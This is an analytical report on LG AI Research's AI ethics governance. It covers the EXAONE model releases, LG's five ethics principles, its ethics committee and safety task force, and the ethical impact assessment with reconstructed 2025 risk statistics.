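# LG AI Research's AI ethics committee and accountability reports

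## What is LG AI Research, and what do its AI ethics principles say?

LG AI Research is the AI laboratory of LG Group, a South Korean conglomerate whose companies make home appliances, displays, batteries and chemicals and run a mobile network. The laboratory develops EXAONE, a family of AI models that LG companies use and that outsiders have been able to download since 2024. LG Group adopted a set of AI ethics principles in August 2022, and the laboratory has since added an ethics committee, a review of each project and a yearly accountability report. Much of this process deals with everyday concerns such as discrimination, copyright and offensive answers. As the models grow, it also matters whether the process could identify a model that is too dangerous to release.

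### The laboratory and its leaders

LG Group launched LG AI Research on 7 December 2020 under LG Management Development Institute, a group company. Sixteen affiliates took part, with a budget of about 200 billion won over three years, according to LG (2020). The laboratory was set up to develop basic AI technology for the whole group and to solve problems inside the affiliates, such as predicting how long a battery will last or finding candidate drugs. Kyunghoon Bae, who had run an AI division at LG Sciencepark, became its head. Honglak Lee, a machine-learning professor at the University of Michigan who had worked at Google Brain, became its chief scientist.

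Bae, the laboratory's first head, left for government after President Lee Jae-myung nominated him as Minister of Science and ICT on 23 June 2025, as The Asia Business Daily's *Bae Kyunghoon, Born in 1976 and Head of LG AI Research Institute* reported. He still held the post in July 2026, according to *CV Kyunghoon BAE Minister of Science and ICT Korea* (2026), a profile from Austria's education and science ministry (BMBWF). His ministry runs the Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project, a state programme under which LG develops its largest models, and assesses those models stage by stage.

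His replacements, Honglak Lee and Woohyung Lim, a specialist in machine learning and speech recognition, became co-heads on 21 July 2025. Lee leads the research organisation in the United States and recruits abroad, while Lim oversees operations in Korea and the expansion of services built on EXAONE, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Appoints Lee Honglak and Lim Woohyung as New Co-Heads*. The duties listed there include no specific responsibility for safety or for approving releases. In LG AI Research's *Opening the Next Chapter with New Leadership*, an interview with both, Lee described a future in which AI plans and acts on its own, in software and through robots, and cited the ethics principles as a basis for transparency and accountability. Lim spoke mainly of practical returns for business.

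The parent institute is also getting a new chief executive. In *하범종 LG 사장, LG경영개발원장 내정…그룹 감사·경영진단 총괄*, Park (2026) reported that LG named Ha Beom-jong to the post on 19 November 2026 and that he will also lead the task force that audits the group's companies. Park mentioned no change of co-heads at the laboratory.

### The EXAONE models

The first EXAONE, unveiled in December 2021, had 300 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The dates below up to January 2026 come from LG AI Research's *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026), and later dates come from LG's announcements and the Korean press.

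| Date | Model | What was new | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | EXAONE 1.0 | 300 billion parameters; two languages, images as well as text | No open weights |
| July 2023 | EXAONE 2.0 | More specialist knowledge, lower cost | No open weights |
| August 2024 | EXAONE 3.0 | A small model of 7.8 billion parameters | Open weights |
| December 2024 | EXAONE 3.5 | Three sizes; better with long texts | Open weights |
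| March 2025 | EXAONE Deep | Reasoning in mathematics, science and coding | Open weights |
| July 2025 | EXAONE 4.0 | Ordinary language use and reasoning in one model | Open weights |
| January 2026 | K-EXAONE | 236 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time | Open weights |
| 2026, by July | EXAONE 4.5 | LG's first open-weight model that also reads images | Open weights |
| 31 July 2026 | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion parameters | Open weights |
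| 9 November 2026 | K-EXAONE 2.5 | Further training of the second K-EXAONE | Free access through an API |

In August 2024, with EXAONE 3.0, LG began publishing the weights (the trained parameters) of its general-purpose models for anyone to download. LG's collections on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, start with that release, as the list beside LGAI-EXAONE's *K-EXAONE-2.0* shows. By LG's count, users had downloaded EXAONE models more than 8.8 million times by December 2025.

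LG has also loosened its licence terms. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a catalogue that grades how open AI models are, lists EXAONE 4.0.1 under LG's own licence, which the Open Source Initiative has not approved. For K-EXAONE 2.0, LG AI Research announced a switch to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits unrestricted commercial use. LG cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, and Apache 2.0 gives it little control over how they use them.

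An API, by contrast, lets outside software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers, so the provider can cut off access. LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5 through an API. Hwang (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, describes it as a model for testing new training techniques and does not mention downloadable weights.

LG now compares its models with the strongest ones abroad. When K-EXAONE passed the state programme's second evaluation in August 2026, Lim said that a much larger model was a necessary step towards competing with global frontier models on equal terms (Park, 2026, *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전*). In November he set a target of January 2027 for an EXAONE model with frontier-class performance. The comparisons LG published with K-EXAONE 2.5 were with Chinese models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software development, LG measured 59.2 points for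 its model and 58.4 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. LG also said a combined score over 24 measures had risen by more than 70% in eight weeks. If the 24-benchmark average of 70.1 that LG gave for K-EXAONE 2.0 in July is out of 100, the combined score must be a different measure, because a 70% rise from 70.1 would exceed 100.

The laboratory also builds specialised models for industry. Nam (2026) reported in *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models* that it presented EXAONE Tabular in September 2026. EXAONE Tabular predicts values from tables of numbers, and LG says it cuts the time a factory needs to respond to model changes by 85%. EXAONE Discovery designs new substances and predicts the results of synthesising them. According to Hwang (2026), in *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준*, the laboratory and LG's household goods company screened 420,000 candidates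 and found an ingredient against hair loss in a day. Customers also include government bodies such as South Korea's interior ministry, which has chosen EXAONE 4.5 to analyse more than 39,000 public safety reports a day. The same set of principles has to cover all of this work, from defect inspection to a 750-billion-parameter model that is openly available for download.

### The five principles

LG published its AI Ethics Principles on 24 August 2022. They apply to everyone in the group who develops or uses AI. There are five, each with two commitments, given here in the sense of the current English version in the report on 2025:

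- Humanity: LG's AI benefits humanity and society, and it respects human rights.
- Fairness: it treats people fairly and respects diversity, and it avoids unfair discrimination based on personal characteristics such as gender, age or disability.
- Safety: it operates safely and robustly, and it "measures and responds to potential risks".
- Accountability: LG defines who is responsible for what in developing and using AI, and it takes responsibility for AI operating as humans intend.
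- Transparency: LG helps customers understand and trust how its AI works, and it manages algorithms and data by set standards.

The English wording has changed slightly since 2022. LG AI Research's original announcement, *LG Presents ‘AI Ethics Principles’ for Trustworthy AI Research*, says that LG's AI "predicts" potential risks, but the current English version uses "measures". The Korean text on LG AI Research's website still uses the verb for predicting. It is also firmer on accountability. In it, LG promises to have verification procedures that keep its AI working as intended, while the English explanation of the same principle mentions only roles and responsibilities.

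In its 2022 announcement, LG traces the principles to two parts of its management creed, creating value for customers and people-oriented management, and to the values that trustworthy AI requires. In explaining fairness and transparency, LG cites a third part of the creed, Jeong-Do Management, its term for doing business honestly and by principle. LG explains safety in more commercial terms. It starts with the trust it earns through high-quality products, promises to verify AI systems to the same end, and only then says it will continuously assess unintended risks. This approach resembles a manufacturer's view of product safety and puts customers first, though a catastrophe caused by a misused model would mostly harm people who never bought anything from LG.

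LG says that it prepared its accountability report in accordance with two public documents, both voluntary. The first is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which 193 member states adopted unanimously in November 2021. It covers human rights, fairness, privacy and the environment, among other topics, and encourages governments and companies to assess the ethical impact of AI systems. The second is South Korea's National Guidelines for AI Ethics of December 2020, which are based on human dignity, the common good and the proper purpose of technology, and list ten requirements, including safety. LG's 2022 announcement of its principles cites neither document, although both were already public and their content clearly overlaps with the principles. Neither document sets a level of AI capability at which a developer must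 stop, so LG could follow both without setting one.

In its 2022 announcement, LG said it would plan the principles' implementation so that they did not "violate or regulate the autonomy of research", which bears on how much force it meant them to have. The Korean original from LG (2022) is narrower, stating that the principles should not serve as a means of regulation or discipline that harms research autonomy. The English wording seems to rule out regulating research at all, while the Korean leaves room for rules that do no such harm. In the same announcement, LG assigned a new task force to examine ethical problems that might arise during research and development, so it did expect some checking. The statement is fair evidence of LG's initial intentions, but it is four years old and predates the project reviews LG runs today, so it is weak evidence of what its reviewers can do now. In any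 case, a rule against releasing a dangerous model need not restrict research, since the laboratory could continue studying the model without publishing it.

### Where catastrophic risk could fit

None of the principles mentions catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable harm, for example through biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over AI. The safety principle comes closest. Its phrase "potential risks" is broad enough to include a model that helps someone make a weapon, and the continuous assessment it promises could include tests of that ability. The humanity principle could also apply, because a mass-casualty event violates the most basic human rights. The accountability principle's commitment that AI should operate as humans intend is relevant to loss of control.

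The principles do not specify how large a potential risk must be before LG holds a model back, or who decides. Under the accountability principle, LG promises defined roles but does not define them. In a separate description of its organisation, it gives final decisions on ethical issues to its AI Ethics Committee. In the foreword to the report on 2025, Lee and Lim call the company's commitment to AI safety and trust "unconditional". But an unconditional commitment still needs a rule for when a test result conflicts with a launch date, and the principles contain none. This is normal for a statement of aims, as companies usually put thresholds and decision-making powers in lower-level procedures.

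Two different procedures could do that work. In an ethics review, reviewers examine a particular project to identify whom it may harm and how. For a hiring tool, for example, they would check whether its training data were lawful, whether it disadvantages women or older applicants, and whether a rejected candidate can get an explanation. They would then agree on remedies with the team. Reviewers usually produce a list of risks with a measure to address each, and the project normally goes ahead once the measures are in place.

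A frontier safety framework is based on what the model can do, whatever the project is for. The developer writes down in advance a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. For example, the threshold might be that the model can give a person without scientific training substantial help towards making a biological weapon. Testers then try to determine whether the model has reached it. If it has, the framework prescribes the safeguards required before release, and someone with the authority to refuse the release records whether they judge those safeguards sufficient. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published frameworks of this type since 2023.

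A model can pass an ethics review and fail a test for dangerous abilities, or the reverse. A chatbot with clean training data, equal treatment of every group and excellent documentation may still be able to help someone poison people, while the hiring tool may be unlawful even if it is far too weak to endanger a city. The argument for setting thresholds early is that a company will find it harder to explain away a bad result if it has already said publicly what would count as one. Critics answer that dangerous abilities are hard to measure, that tests can miss them, and that a company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them. Ethics reviews catch ordinary harms, which are far more frequent than catastrophes and which a framework built around catastrophe would miss.

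A company can add thresholds and the power to refuse a release to an ethics review it already runs. A developer that publishes its model's weights has to make this decision before the upload, because it can't shut the model off afterwards as it could if it sold access through an API.

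## Who sits on the ethics committee, and what is it empowered to do?

The AI Ethics Committee is LG AI Research's highest body for AI ethics. According to the company's report on 2025, the committee sets the strategic direction, reviews ethical issues, and makes the final decision on them. Executives sit on it, but LG's description of the committee does not name them, and the English and Korean editions of the report differ on whether outsiders have a role.

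### The organisation chart

The Korean edition of LG AI Research's accountability report, *2025 LG AI 윤리 책무성 보고서* (2026), lists the committee's members as "internal executives, external advisers", but the English edition, also published on 19 February 2026, lists only "Internal Executives". The discrepancy matters because outsiders are the usual check on a committee of managers. Perhaps the translator left out the advisers because they only advise while the executives decide, but LG gives no explanation. The Korean edition also limits the committee to issues within the laboratory, a limit the English edition doesn't mention.

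The AI Ethics Office does the daily work. Its ethics specialists plan and run the ethical impact assessment that every project goes through, follow AI policy abroad, manage partnerships and train staff. Two of the laboratory's ethicists, Soyoung An and Myoungshin Kim, discussed their job in LG AI Research's *Why AI Ethicists Constantly Challenge*, an interview that followed the first accountability report in 2024. An said that an ethicist has to ask what problems a technology will cause and work out responses. Kim, whose background is in policy, admitted to sometimes being stumped by developers' specialised answers and relying on An to explain them. The executives on the committee probably have the same difficulty with some issues and depend heavily on how well the office briefs them.

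The AI Safety Task Force, which LG set up in 2025, works directly on the models. Its members come from ethics, policy, model research, service planning and the development of guardrails, the filters that keep a model from giving harmful answers. Ethics staff set the standards, researchers turn them into technical measures, and service managers report risks they see from the user's side. The task force's listed tasks all concern making models safer and don't include judging whether a model is safe enough. It also maintains LG's list of 226 AI risk categories. LG credits the group with "meaningful improvements" in the safety of EXAONE and of ChatEXAONE, the chat service built on it.

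Ordinary employees can join the Advocacy Network, which helps plan the laboratory's AI ethics seminars and suggests improvements to ethics policy. Staff who attend the seminars include lawyers, designers, business developers and researchers, according to LG AI Research's *Red Team Research Trends and Applications for Generative AI*. LG does not describe the network as a way to bring a particular model before the committee.

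Two other bodies link the laboratory to the rest of LG Group. The AI Council consists of the group companies' chief technology officers or CDOs (usually chief digital or data officers), and LG lists no tasks for it. The AI Ethics Working Group brings together ethics officers from the main affiliates every quarter to compare practice, discuss new regulation and look for joint solutions. LG gives it a consultative role with no power to make decisions. Affiliates also have their own arrangements. LG Electronics, for example, runs a separate governance system for responsible AI that involves its research, quality, legal and information security departments.

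It is less clear whether the committee itself has any role across the group. In the slides *Ethical Issues Surrounding the Future of AI in Education*, Myoung-Shin Kim (2024), the laboratory's principal policy officer, listed the committee, along with recruitment and education, among the things LG AI Research contributes to LG's affiliates. The later, more specific Korean organisation chart suggests that the committee decides only for the laboratory.

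### From a task force to a committee

LG did not mention a committee when it announced its ethics principles in August 2022. A new ethics-check task force was to examine research and train employees. LG also planned a working group with ten affiliates, including LG Electronics, LG Chem and the mobile operator LG Uplus, for the end of that year. LG AI Research was to use what the two groups learned to write ethics guidelines for particular fields of AI by 2023 and share them with the affiliates.

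The committee first appears in LG's public statements in early 2024, though it may have existed for some time before then. When LG AI Research announced its partnership with UNESCO in November 2023, it named only an "AI Impact Assessment TF" and the working group. The Asia Business Daily's *LG Partners with UNESCO to Collaborate on AI Ethics Implementation* called the first of these the "AI Ethics Check Task Force", so the two names probably refer to the same body. By February 2024, LG described a much larger structure in its press release *‘유네스코 AI 윤리 글로벌 포럼’에 국내 기업 유일 참가* (2024), with an ethics committee, a secretariat, a red team and a voluntary staff group in addition to the working group.

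LG's 2024 press release said that experts in technology, law and policy from inside and outside the company took part in the committee. Two years later, the Korean report describes a committee of executives and outside advisers, while the English report mentions only executives. Read literally, these descriptions mean that outsiders went from taking part to advising, or left the committee. But press releases are often imprecise about such roles, and the outsiders may never have had a vote in 2024. The later reports are better evidence of who decides now, and both name executives first.

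Most of the other bodies from 2024 still exist. The secretariat is now translated as the AI Ethics Office, but its Korean name is the same. The voluntary staff group is similar enough to the Advocacy Network that it could be its predecessor, although LG does not say so. The working group still meets every quarter.

The red team is missing from the 2025 chart. In 2024 its job was to find bias and errors in models and weak points in systems. LG still does this kind of testing, and reports that both internal teams and outside specialist organisations did red teaming in 2025. It does not say whether it dissolved the separate team, renamed it or moved its members to the AI Safety Task Force. The task force would be a logical place for them, since it has the technical staff and maintains the risk list that the testers used, but red teaming is not among its listed tasks. If the task force did absorb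 the team, the people who build EXAONE's safeguards may now also be the ones who try to break them. They would know where to look but have less incentive to find problems. Outside testers reduce that conflict of interest, provided their findings reach someone other than the developers.

Frequent reorganisation can weaken ethics work. *책임 있는 AI를 위한 기업의 노력과 시사점* (장, 노 and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of companies by South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute, cites research by Sanna Ali and colleagues that names it as an obstacle, along with ethics units' lack of authority. LG has changed its structure at least twice since 2022, but apart from the red team, it has mostly kept or added bodies, and the office and the working group have had time to build up experience.

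### How an issue would reach the committee

LG describes the beginning of the process and the end, but very little of what happens between them. Suppose that a team building a customer-service assistant finds that users can talk it into revealing personal data, and that the only reliable remedy would delay the project by months. As far as LG's description allows, the issue would travel like this:

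1. The team records the problem in the ethical impact assessment and proposes a remedy. LG states this.
2. It gives the remedy a priority, a person in charge and a deadline. LG states this too.
3. The team objects to the delay, and the AI Ethics Office takes up the disagreement. This is inferred from the office's role in running the assessment.
4. If the weakness lies in EXAONE itself, the AI Safety Task Force looks for a technical solution. This is inferred from its list of tasks.
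5. The office refers the issue to the committee. This is inferred, because LG does not state who may refer an issue or when someone must.
6. The committee reviews the issue and takes the final decision. LG states this.
7. The team carries out the decision and the office checks that it has done so. This is inferred, since LG describes such a check for remedies agreed in the assessment but not for decisions of the committee.

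The fifth step matters most. The assessment has four priority levels, and LG does not say whether issues at the highest level go to the committee automatically. Informal referral may be enough for an obvious problem in a laboratory where the ethics staff know the executives. It is less reliable when a project team has underestimated a risk, because people outside the team may then see no reason to refer it.

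After LG's software traces where a training dataset comes from, human lawyers make the final judgement on the legal risk and take responsibility for it. LG does not explain how this fits with the committee's final say on ethical issues. For example, it might be lawful to use a dataset of personal stories posted online, but the people who wrote them might object. Either the lawyers or the committee could then reasonably claim the right to decide whether to use it.

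### What a charter would settle

LG's account of its ethics committee and review procedures does not include a charter, a short document that sets out who the members are, how cases reach them and what they can order. Companies that want their ethics committee to have real power usually write one. The table shows what the two editions of the report on 2025 include in that account instead.

| Item in a typical charter | English edition | Korean edition |
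|---|---|---|
| Named members | "Internal Executives", no names | Internal executives and external advisers, no names |
| Chair | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside members | None listed | Advisers, with no mention of a vote |
| Quorum | Not stated | Not stated |
| Meeting frequency | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grounds for referral | Ethical issues, no criteria | Ethical issues within the laboratory, no criteria |
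| Veto | Final decision, no explicit veto | Final decision, no explicit veto |
| Appeal | Not stated | Not stated |
| Protection for dissenters | Not stated | Not stated |
| Line to a board | Not stated | Not stated |

LG may well have internal rules on some of these points, since an executive committee can hardly work without a chair or someone to call its meetings. Still, the missing details make it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the committee is. The strength of its right to make the final decision depends heavily on whether certain test results go to it automatically or a project manager can choose not to ask for a decision. Without a quorum, two executives could settle a difficult case. "Final decision-making" would naturally include the power to stop a project, but LG does not state that it does, or that it extends to the release of a model.

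Other companies have published more. Kakao, a South Korean internet company, named the head of its technology division as chair of its technology ethics committee. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes First Technology Ethics Report*, it also disclosed that the committee had eight members, including chief technology officers of its affiliates, and had held 11 regular meetings in 2023. The committee appears no more independent than LG's, but readers can see who is responsible and that it meets. At Microsoft, the board of directors oversees the responsible AI policy, according to 장 and colleagues.

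LG's chart has no line from the committee to anyone above it. The most obvious one would run to the laboratory's parent institute. Ha Beom-jong will head both the institute and the group's audits, so an employee who thought the committee had made a serious mistake could in principle turn to someone with audit powers. LG does not describe such a route in its account of the committee.

In the 2024 slides, Myoung-Shin Kim argued against writing a fully detailed framework for AI governance at the outset, preferring to settle first the points on which society already agrees and to update the rules as the technology changes. This is a fair reason not to fix every threshold in advance, but a weaker one for leaving out a chair, a quorum or a right of appeal, which do not depend on what the models can do. A threshold written for the models of 2024 might make little sense for those of 2026.

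LG's accounts of its governance do not report any particular decision by the committee. LG's report on 2025 gives the number of risks that project teams identified and the share of remedies they carried out, but it does not attribute these results to the committee. Two LG AI Research articles summarizing its reports, *Responsible AI* for 2024 and *Proving Safety, Ensuring Trust* for 2025, cover governance without mentioning a case that the committee decided. Perhaps few cases reach the committee because the teams and the office settle them first, which would be a good sign if the hard ones still reached it. Or the committee may decide cases regularly and keep them private, as many companies would. LG could show which is the case, without revealing business secrets, by publishing how many cases the committee heard and how often it asked for changes.

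### A committee of executives

Executives are useful on an ethics committee because they control budgets, staff and schedules, so they can delay a project. An ethics specialist without that authority can warn about a project but can't stop it. 장 and colleagues found that the heads of dedicated AI safety units tend to hold top executive rank, with the power to halt or change the development and deployment of high-risk models. They mention no such power in their description of LG. But if LG's executives do use their authority on the committee's behalf, LG has avoided one of the most common weaknesses of ethics units.

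The same people are also responsible for the models' success. The laboratory must pass the state programme's evaluations and meet Lim's January 2027 target. LG does not say whether Lim sits on the committee, but any senior executive there would feel pressure to meet that date. The Korean researchers, citing Ali and colleagues, identify another obstacle in company cultures that put new products ahead of ethics. A committee of executives has no built-in protection against such a culture, because its members are largely the people who set it.

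Yucheol Kim, the laboratory's head of strategy since 2021, combines the two roles. He manages its research portfolio and is responsible for strategic partnerships and AI ethics governance, according to a speaker profile from UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative for companies. He led the release of the ethics principles and set up the risk management process that preceded today's assessment. He still held the post in February 2026, when he represented the laboratory at an event on AI governance in New Delhi, according to LG AI Research's *A New Benchmark for Trust at the India AI Summit*. This doesn't prove that he sits on the committee, although he is an obvious candidate. With both jobs, he can raise ethical questions while LG is still choosing its projects, when changes are easier to make, but he also has to consider how any delay would affect a portfolio that he manages himself.

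Executives with a conflict of interest may still decide well. A data leak or a discriminatory product could bring lawsuits and lose customers, so concern for the company's reputation may be enough to make them careful about such harms. That concern gives less protection against the misuse of a downloaded model, which would be hard to trace back to LG. An said in the 2024 interview that a company that publishes all its AI technology could make malicious use easier. The ethics staff therefore understand the danger, but their role is to advise the executives, who make the decisions.

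Outside members would help, but they depend on the company for information, usually have other jobs, and are often chosen by the executives they are meant to check. The external advisers mentioned in the Korean edition would be a stronger safeguard if they could see test results directly, put a case on the agenda and have their objections recorded. Otherwise, the executives could ignore their advice. On the published evidence, the committee seems well suited to enforcing ordinary remedies, such as replacing a doubtful dataset or clarifying who is responsible for a service, but there is much less reason to be confident that it would refuse something its own members badly wanted.

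## How does the ethical impact assessment work?

The AI Ethical Impact Assessment is a bigger part of LG AI Research's daily work than the ethics committee is. Since 2024, every AI project has had to go through it, from planning to completion. The project team looks for ways its work could harm people or break the law, agrees on remedies, and tries to carry them out before the project ends. In 2025, teams recorded 219 risks in about 60 projects and addressed 82% of them.

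### The five stages

Stage 1 is a survey of the project's characteristics, which gives the team a first estimate of the overall risk. Kim, the laboratory's principal policy officer, included some of the questions in the 2024 slides. Staff consider whether anyone could apply the project in a high-risk area, whether it could cause physical, mental or financial harm, and whether it affects vulnerable people such as children or irregular workers. Questions about the data include whether it contains medical information and covers enough regions and population groups. Staff also consider whether users could harm people by misusing the system, deliberately or by accident.

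In stage 2, the team turns its answers into specific risk scenarios. LG AI Research sorts them into four groups:

- Data: unrepresentative data, careless preprocessing (the cleaning and labelling of data before training), and copyright or licence problems.
- Model: breaches of open-source licences, and models whose results nobody can explain.
- System: unclear responsibilities, systems that fail too easily, and misuse by users.
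- Stakeholders: projects with no clearly defined end user, and harm to people whom the system affects.

In stage 3, the team works out a remedy for each scenario. In stage 4, it gives each remedy a priority, a person in charge and a deadline. The priorities are P0 (highest), P1 (high), P2 (mid-to-long term) and P3 (optional). In stage 5, when the project ends, each remedy is classed as "implemented" or "not implemented", and LG documents the whole process.

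Suppose that a team is building a tool to rank job applicants. Its record might look like this, with all details invented:

| Risk | Group | Remedy | Priority | Owner and deadline | At completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few older applicants in the training records | Data | Add records and compare scores by age | P0 | Data lead, before training | Implemented |
| A component's licence may forbid commercial use | Model | Replace the component | P1 | Lead developer, before testing | Implemented |
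| Nobody has to answer applicants' complaints | System | Agree on responsibilities with the customer | P1 | Project manager, before delivery | Implemented |
| Rejected applicants cannot learn the reason | Model | Build an explanation feature | P2 | Research lead, before delivery | Not implemented |

The team has carried out three of its four remedies, a rate of 75%. The remedy in the first row counts as implemented because the team added records and compared the scores, but the tool may still rank older applicants lower. LG states that stage 5 ensures that teams have effectively addressed the risks, but the two possible results only show whether a team did what it had planned. LG AI Research claims less in the Korean edition, where it calls this stage a check on whether implementation is complete. To find out whether the risk fell, the team would have to repeat the comparison and decide beforehand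 how large a gap in scores it would accept.

The fourth row shows a problem with the priorities. LG says that teams set them by the significance of the issue and the complexity of resolving it, but it does not explain how they combine the two. Considering difficulty helps a team plan its work, since quick fixes can go first, but it could also push a serious issue with no easy solution into the mid-to-long-term category. An outsider who saw "P2" on a risk would not know whether the team considered it minor or hard to solve. Separate scores for severity and difficulty would avoid this.

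Project teams do much of the assessment themselves. LG describes it as voluntary governance, meaning that researchers ask and answer the ethical questions about their own work, although taking part is mandatory. The laboratory helps by discussing likely problems with project planners and researchers, according to *AI at the Center of the Global Human Rights Discussions*, its account of a UN forum in November 2024. Self-assessment makes good use of the team's knowledge of its data and code, but the team also wants to finish on time and may overlook the same problem in the assessment that it overlooked in the design. LG does not state whether the team or the AI Ethics Office makes the final check in stage 5.

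### What can hold a project back

LG made the assessment mandatory for all research projects, as the Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reported in February 2025. A company can enforce such a rule with project management software that blocks a project's next stage until the team has finished its assessment. In its account of the assessment, LG does not describe such a block or explain what happens to a team that skips the assessment. LG may have a block but consider it too technical to mention, or the AI Ethics Office may just remind people.

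Even a strict block could be either a completion gate or a risk gate. With a completion gate, a project moves on once the team has filled in the form. The team with the hiring tool could record that its model ranks older applicants lower, name someone to deal with it, set a deadline, and continue. With a risk gate, the project moves on only if someone judges the remaining risk acceptable. That requires a standard, such as a maximum difference in scores between age groups, and a person who can refuse approval.

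A completion gate is still useful because it makes people think about a problem while the design is still easy to change. It also leaves a record, so it is harder to claim later that nobody knew about the problem. And it is easier to apply consistently across 60 projects as varied as battery research and chatbots. A risk gate takes more time and expertise, and it offers little protection if the person in charge is under pressure to approve everything. But only a risk gate can stop a project whose team has described its dangers well and wants to go ahead anyway.

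LG's assessment appears closer to a completion gate than to a risk gate. In 2025, nearly a fifth of the risks were still open at the completion check, so a team can complete a project without carrying out every remedy. LG could still require teams to deal with P0 risks before completion, but it doesn't mention such a rule, and its description of stage 5 includes no result that would prevent completion.

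Another LG company, the mobile operator LG Uplus, has described something closer to a risk gate. It rates the risk of an AI service as high, medium or low, goes through a 40-item checklist, and has testers attack the service to find weaknesses. It uses the results to decide whether the service is suitable for deployment or operation, and it can ask for changes first. The system was not yet fully staffed at the time of the report on 2025, which lists the ethics committee responsible for final decisions as "scheduled to operate". LG Uplus checks its services from development to operation, whereas the laboratory's assessment starts at the planning stage, when a project may be little more than an idea. Still, the laboratory could add a similar approval step when a project leaves research.

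### From a pilot to every project

The laboratory tested the assessment in 2022 and 2023 before extending it to all projects. This pilot was probably what it then called the AI Risk Management Process. According to LG AI Research's *“Accountability Report on AI Ethics” Released, Highlighting a Year of Progress*, an article on its first report, the process had three steps and covered only selected projects. First, a group of experts from different fields reviewed each project for ethical problems. They then prioritized the problems by potential risk and by how hard they would be to resolve. The last step consisted of documentation and a check that the team had dealt with the problems. One of the main cases LG presented was a project to make customer consultation more efficient.

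The current version splits the same work into smaller steps and gives every remedy a named owner and a deadline. These changes are improvements, because problems that nobody is responsible for tend to stay unsolved. Reviewing all projects also removed the risk that someone would leave out an awkward one. The pilot's first step may have been stronger, because a mixed group of experts examined the project. Today's stage 1 survey relies more on the team's own answers, probably because LG could not assemble such a group 60 or 70 times a year.

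In 2024, the first year of full coverage, teams assessed more than 70 projects and found 229 potential risks. LG AI Research's *Responsible AI* reports that data problems, mainly involving copyright and sensitive personal data, made up 46% of these risks. The other three groups each made up between 16% and 19%. Remedies included checks of individual datasets, feedback and monitoring systems, and better management of users' rights.

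The kind of risk depended on how close a project was to a finished product. According to LG's slides from December 2024, data problems accounted for 36% of the risks in basic research, 43% in applied research and 69% in LG's own development projects, but 45% in development projects with partners. The share of stakeholder problems fell from 28% in basic research to 14% in applied research and apparently zero in development. This is probably because a basic research team often does not know who will use its results, while a product team knows its customer but has to worry about whether it may legally use its data commercially.

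In 2025, the number of assessed projects fell to about 60, but teams recorded almost as many risks as before, so the average rose from just over three per project to more than three and a half. Teams may have become more thorough with practice, or the projects may have become riskier. LG doesn't publish its total number of projects, so outsiders can't check whether the assessment covered all of them. It is also unclear how LG counts a large model. If the whole development of K-EXAONE was one project, it may count the same as a small study in the statistics.

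### The results for 2025

LG published the share of risks in each group and the percentage that teams had addressed by the end of their projects. It did not publish the number of risks in each group, so the last two columns of the table are a reconstruction. The rest of the table comes from LG. The percentages in the third column are shares of the total of 219.

| Group | Share of risks | Commonest issues | Addressed | Reconstructed count | Still open |
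|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 60% | Unrepresentative data (19%), copyright (13%), poor preprocessing (13%) | 85.5% | 112 of 131 | 19 |
| System | 18% | Unclear roles and responsibilities (14%) | 77.5% | 31 of 40 | 9 |
| Model | 13% | Open-source licences (8%), poor explainability (5%) | 82.14% | 23 of 28 | 5 |
| Stakeholders | 9% | No clearly defined end user (8%) | 70% | 14 of 20 | 6 |
| All | 100% | | 82.19% | 180 of 219 | 39 |

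The counts can be reconstructed by finding whole numbers that fit both a group's share of the 219 risks and the percentage of its risks that were addressed. Data risks make up about 60% of the total, which is 131 or 132. Addressing 112 out of 131 gives the 85.5% rate, and no whole number out of 132 does. Each of the other groups also has only one pair of numbers that fits. The four groups add up to exactly 219 risks, 180 of them addressed, which matches the overall rate of 82.19%. The counts are therefore very probably right, although LG has not confirmed them.

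Data problems rose from roughly 105 in 2024 to 131 in 2025, even though there were fewer projects. Teams responded with fairly ordinary technical work. For example, researchers made training data more representative by adding questions from real users and database queries written in different ways. They also had several people label the same data, compared the results, and logged how they processed the data. To address copyright problems, they reviewed individual datasets, which LG's dataset-tracing software helps them do.

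Unclear responsibility also rose from 8% of all risks the year before to 14%. LG attributes this to its growing number of outside partners. When two organisations develop a model together, they may not have agreed who corrects it after a failure or who answers to a customer. Teams proposed clearer definitions of roles, regular progress meetings and closer partnerships. The system group had a lower completion rate than the data group, perhaps because a team can replace a dataset by itself but needs a partner's consent to change a contract.

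These disputes over roles account for 30 or 31 of the 40 risks in the system group. That leaves nine or ten for everything else, including misuse by users and systems that fail too easily. Some cases of misuse may appear under harm to stakeholders, but that group contains only two or three risks besides undefined end users. Teams therefore recorded at most about a dozen risks of these kinds across about 60 projects. Perhaps most projects, such as tools for factories, offered few opportunities for misuse. The survey includes a question about misuse, so a missing question doesn't explain the low number. The low number does suggest that the assessment mostly finds problems with data, contracts and licences.

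### What the completion rate leaves out

LG reports that the overall rate rose by 1.22 percentage points, from 80.97% in 2024 to 82.19%. The 2024 figure does not match the 229 risks LG reported for that year, since addressing 185 of them would give 80.79% and addressing 186 would give 81.22%. LG may have swapped two digits of 80.79%. It may also have left out three risks, perhaps because a project was cancelled, and calculated the rate as 183 out of 226, which gives 80.97%. No other total within ten of 229 can give that figure.

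The possible error makes little difference to the result. An increase of 1.22 points corresponds to fewer than three of the 219 risks, and the corrected increase would be 1.4 points, or about three risks. A couple of postponed projects could easily cause a change of that size, so the figures are consistent with a process that worked about equally well in both years.

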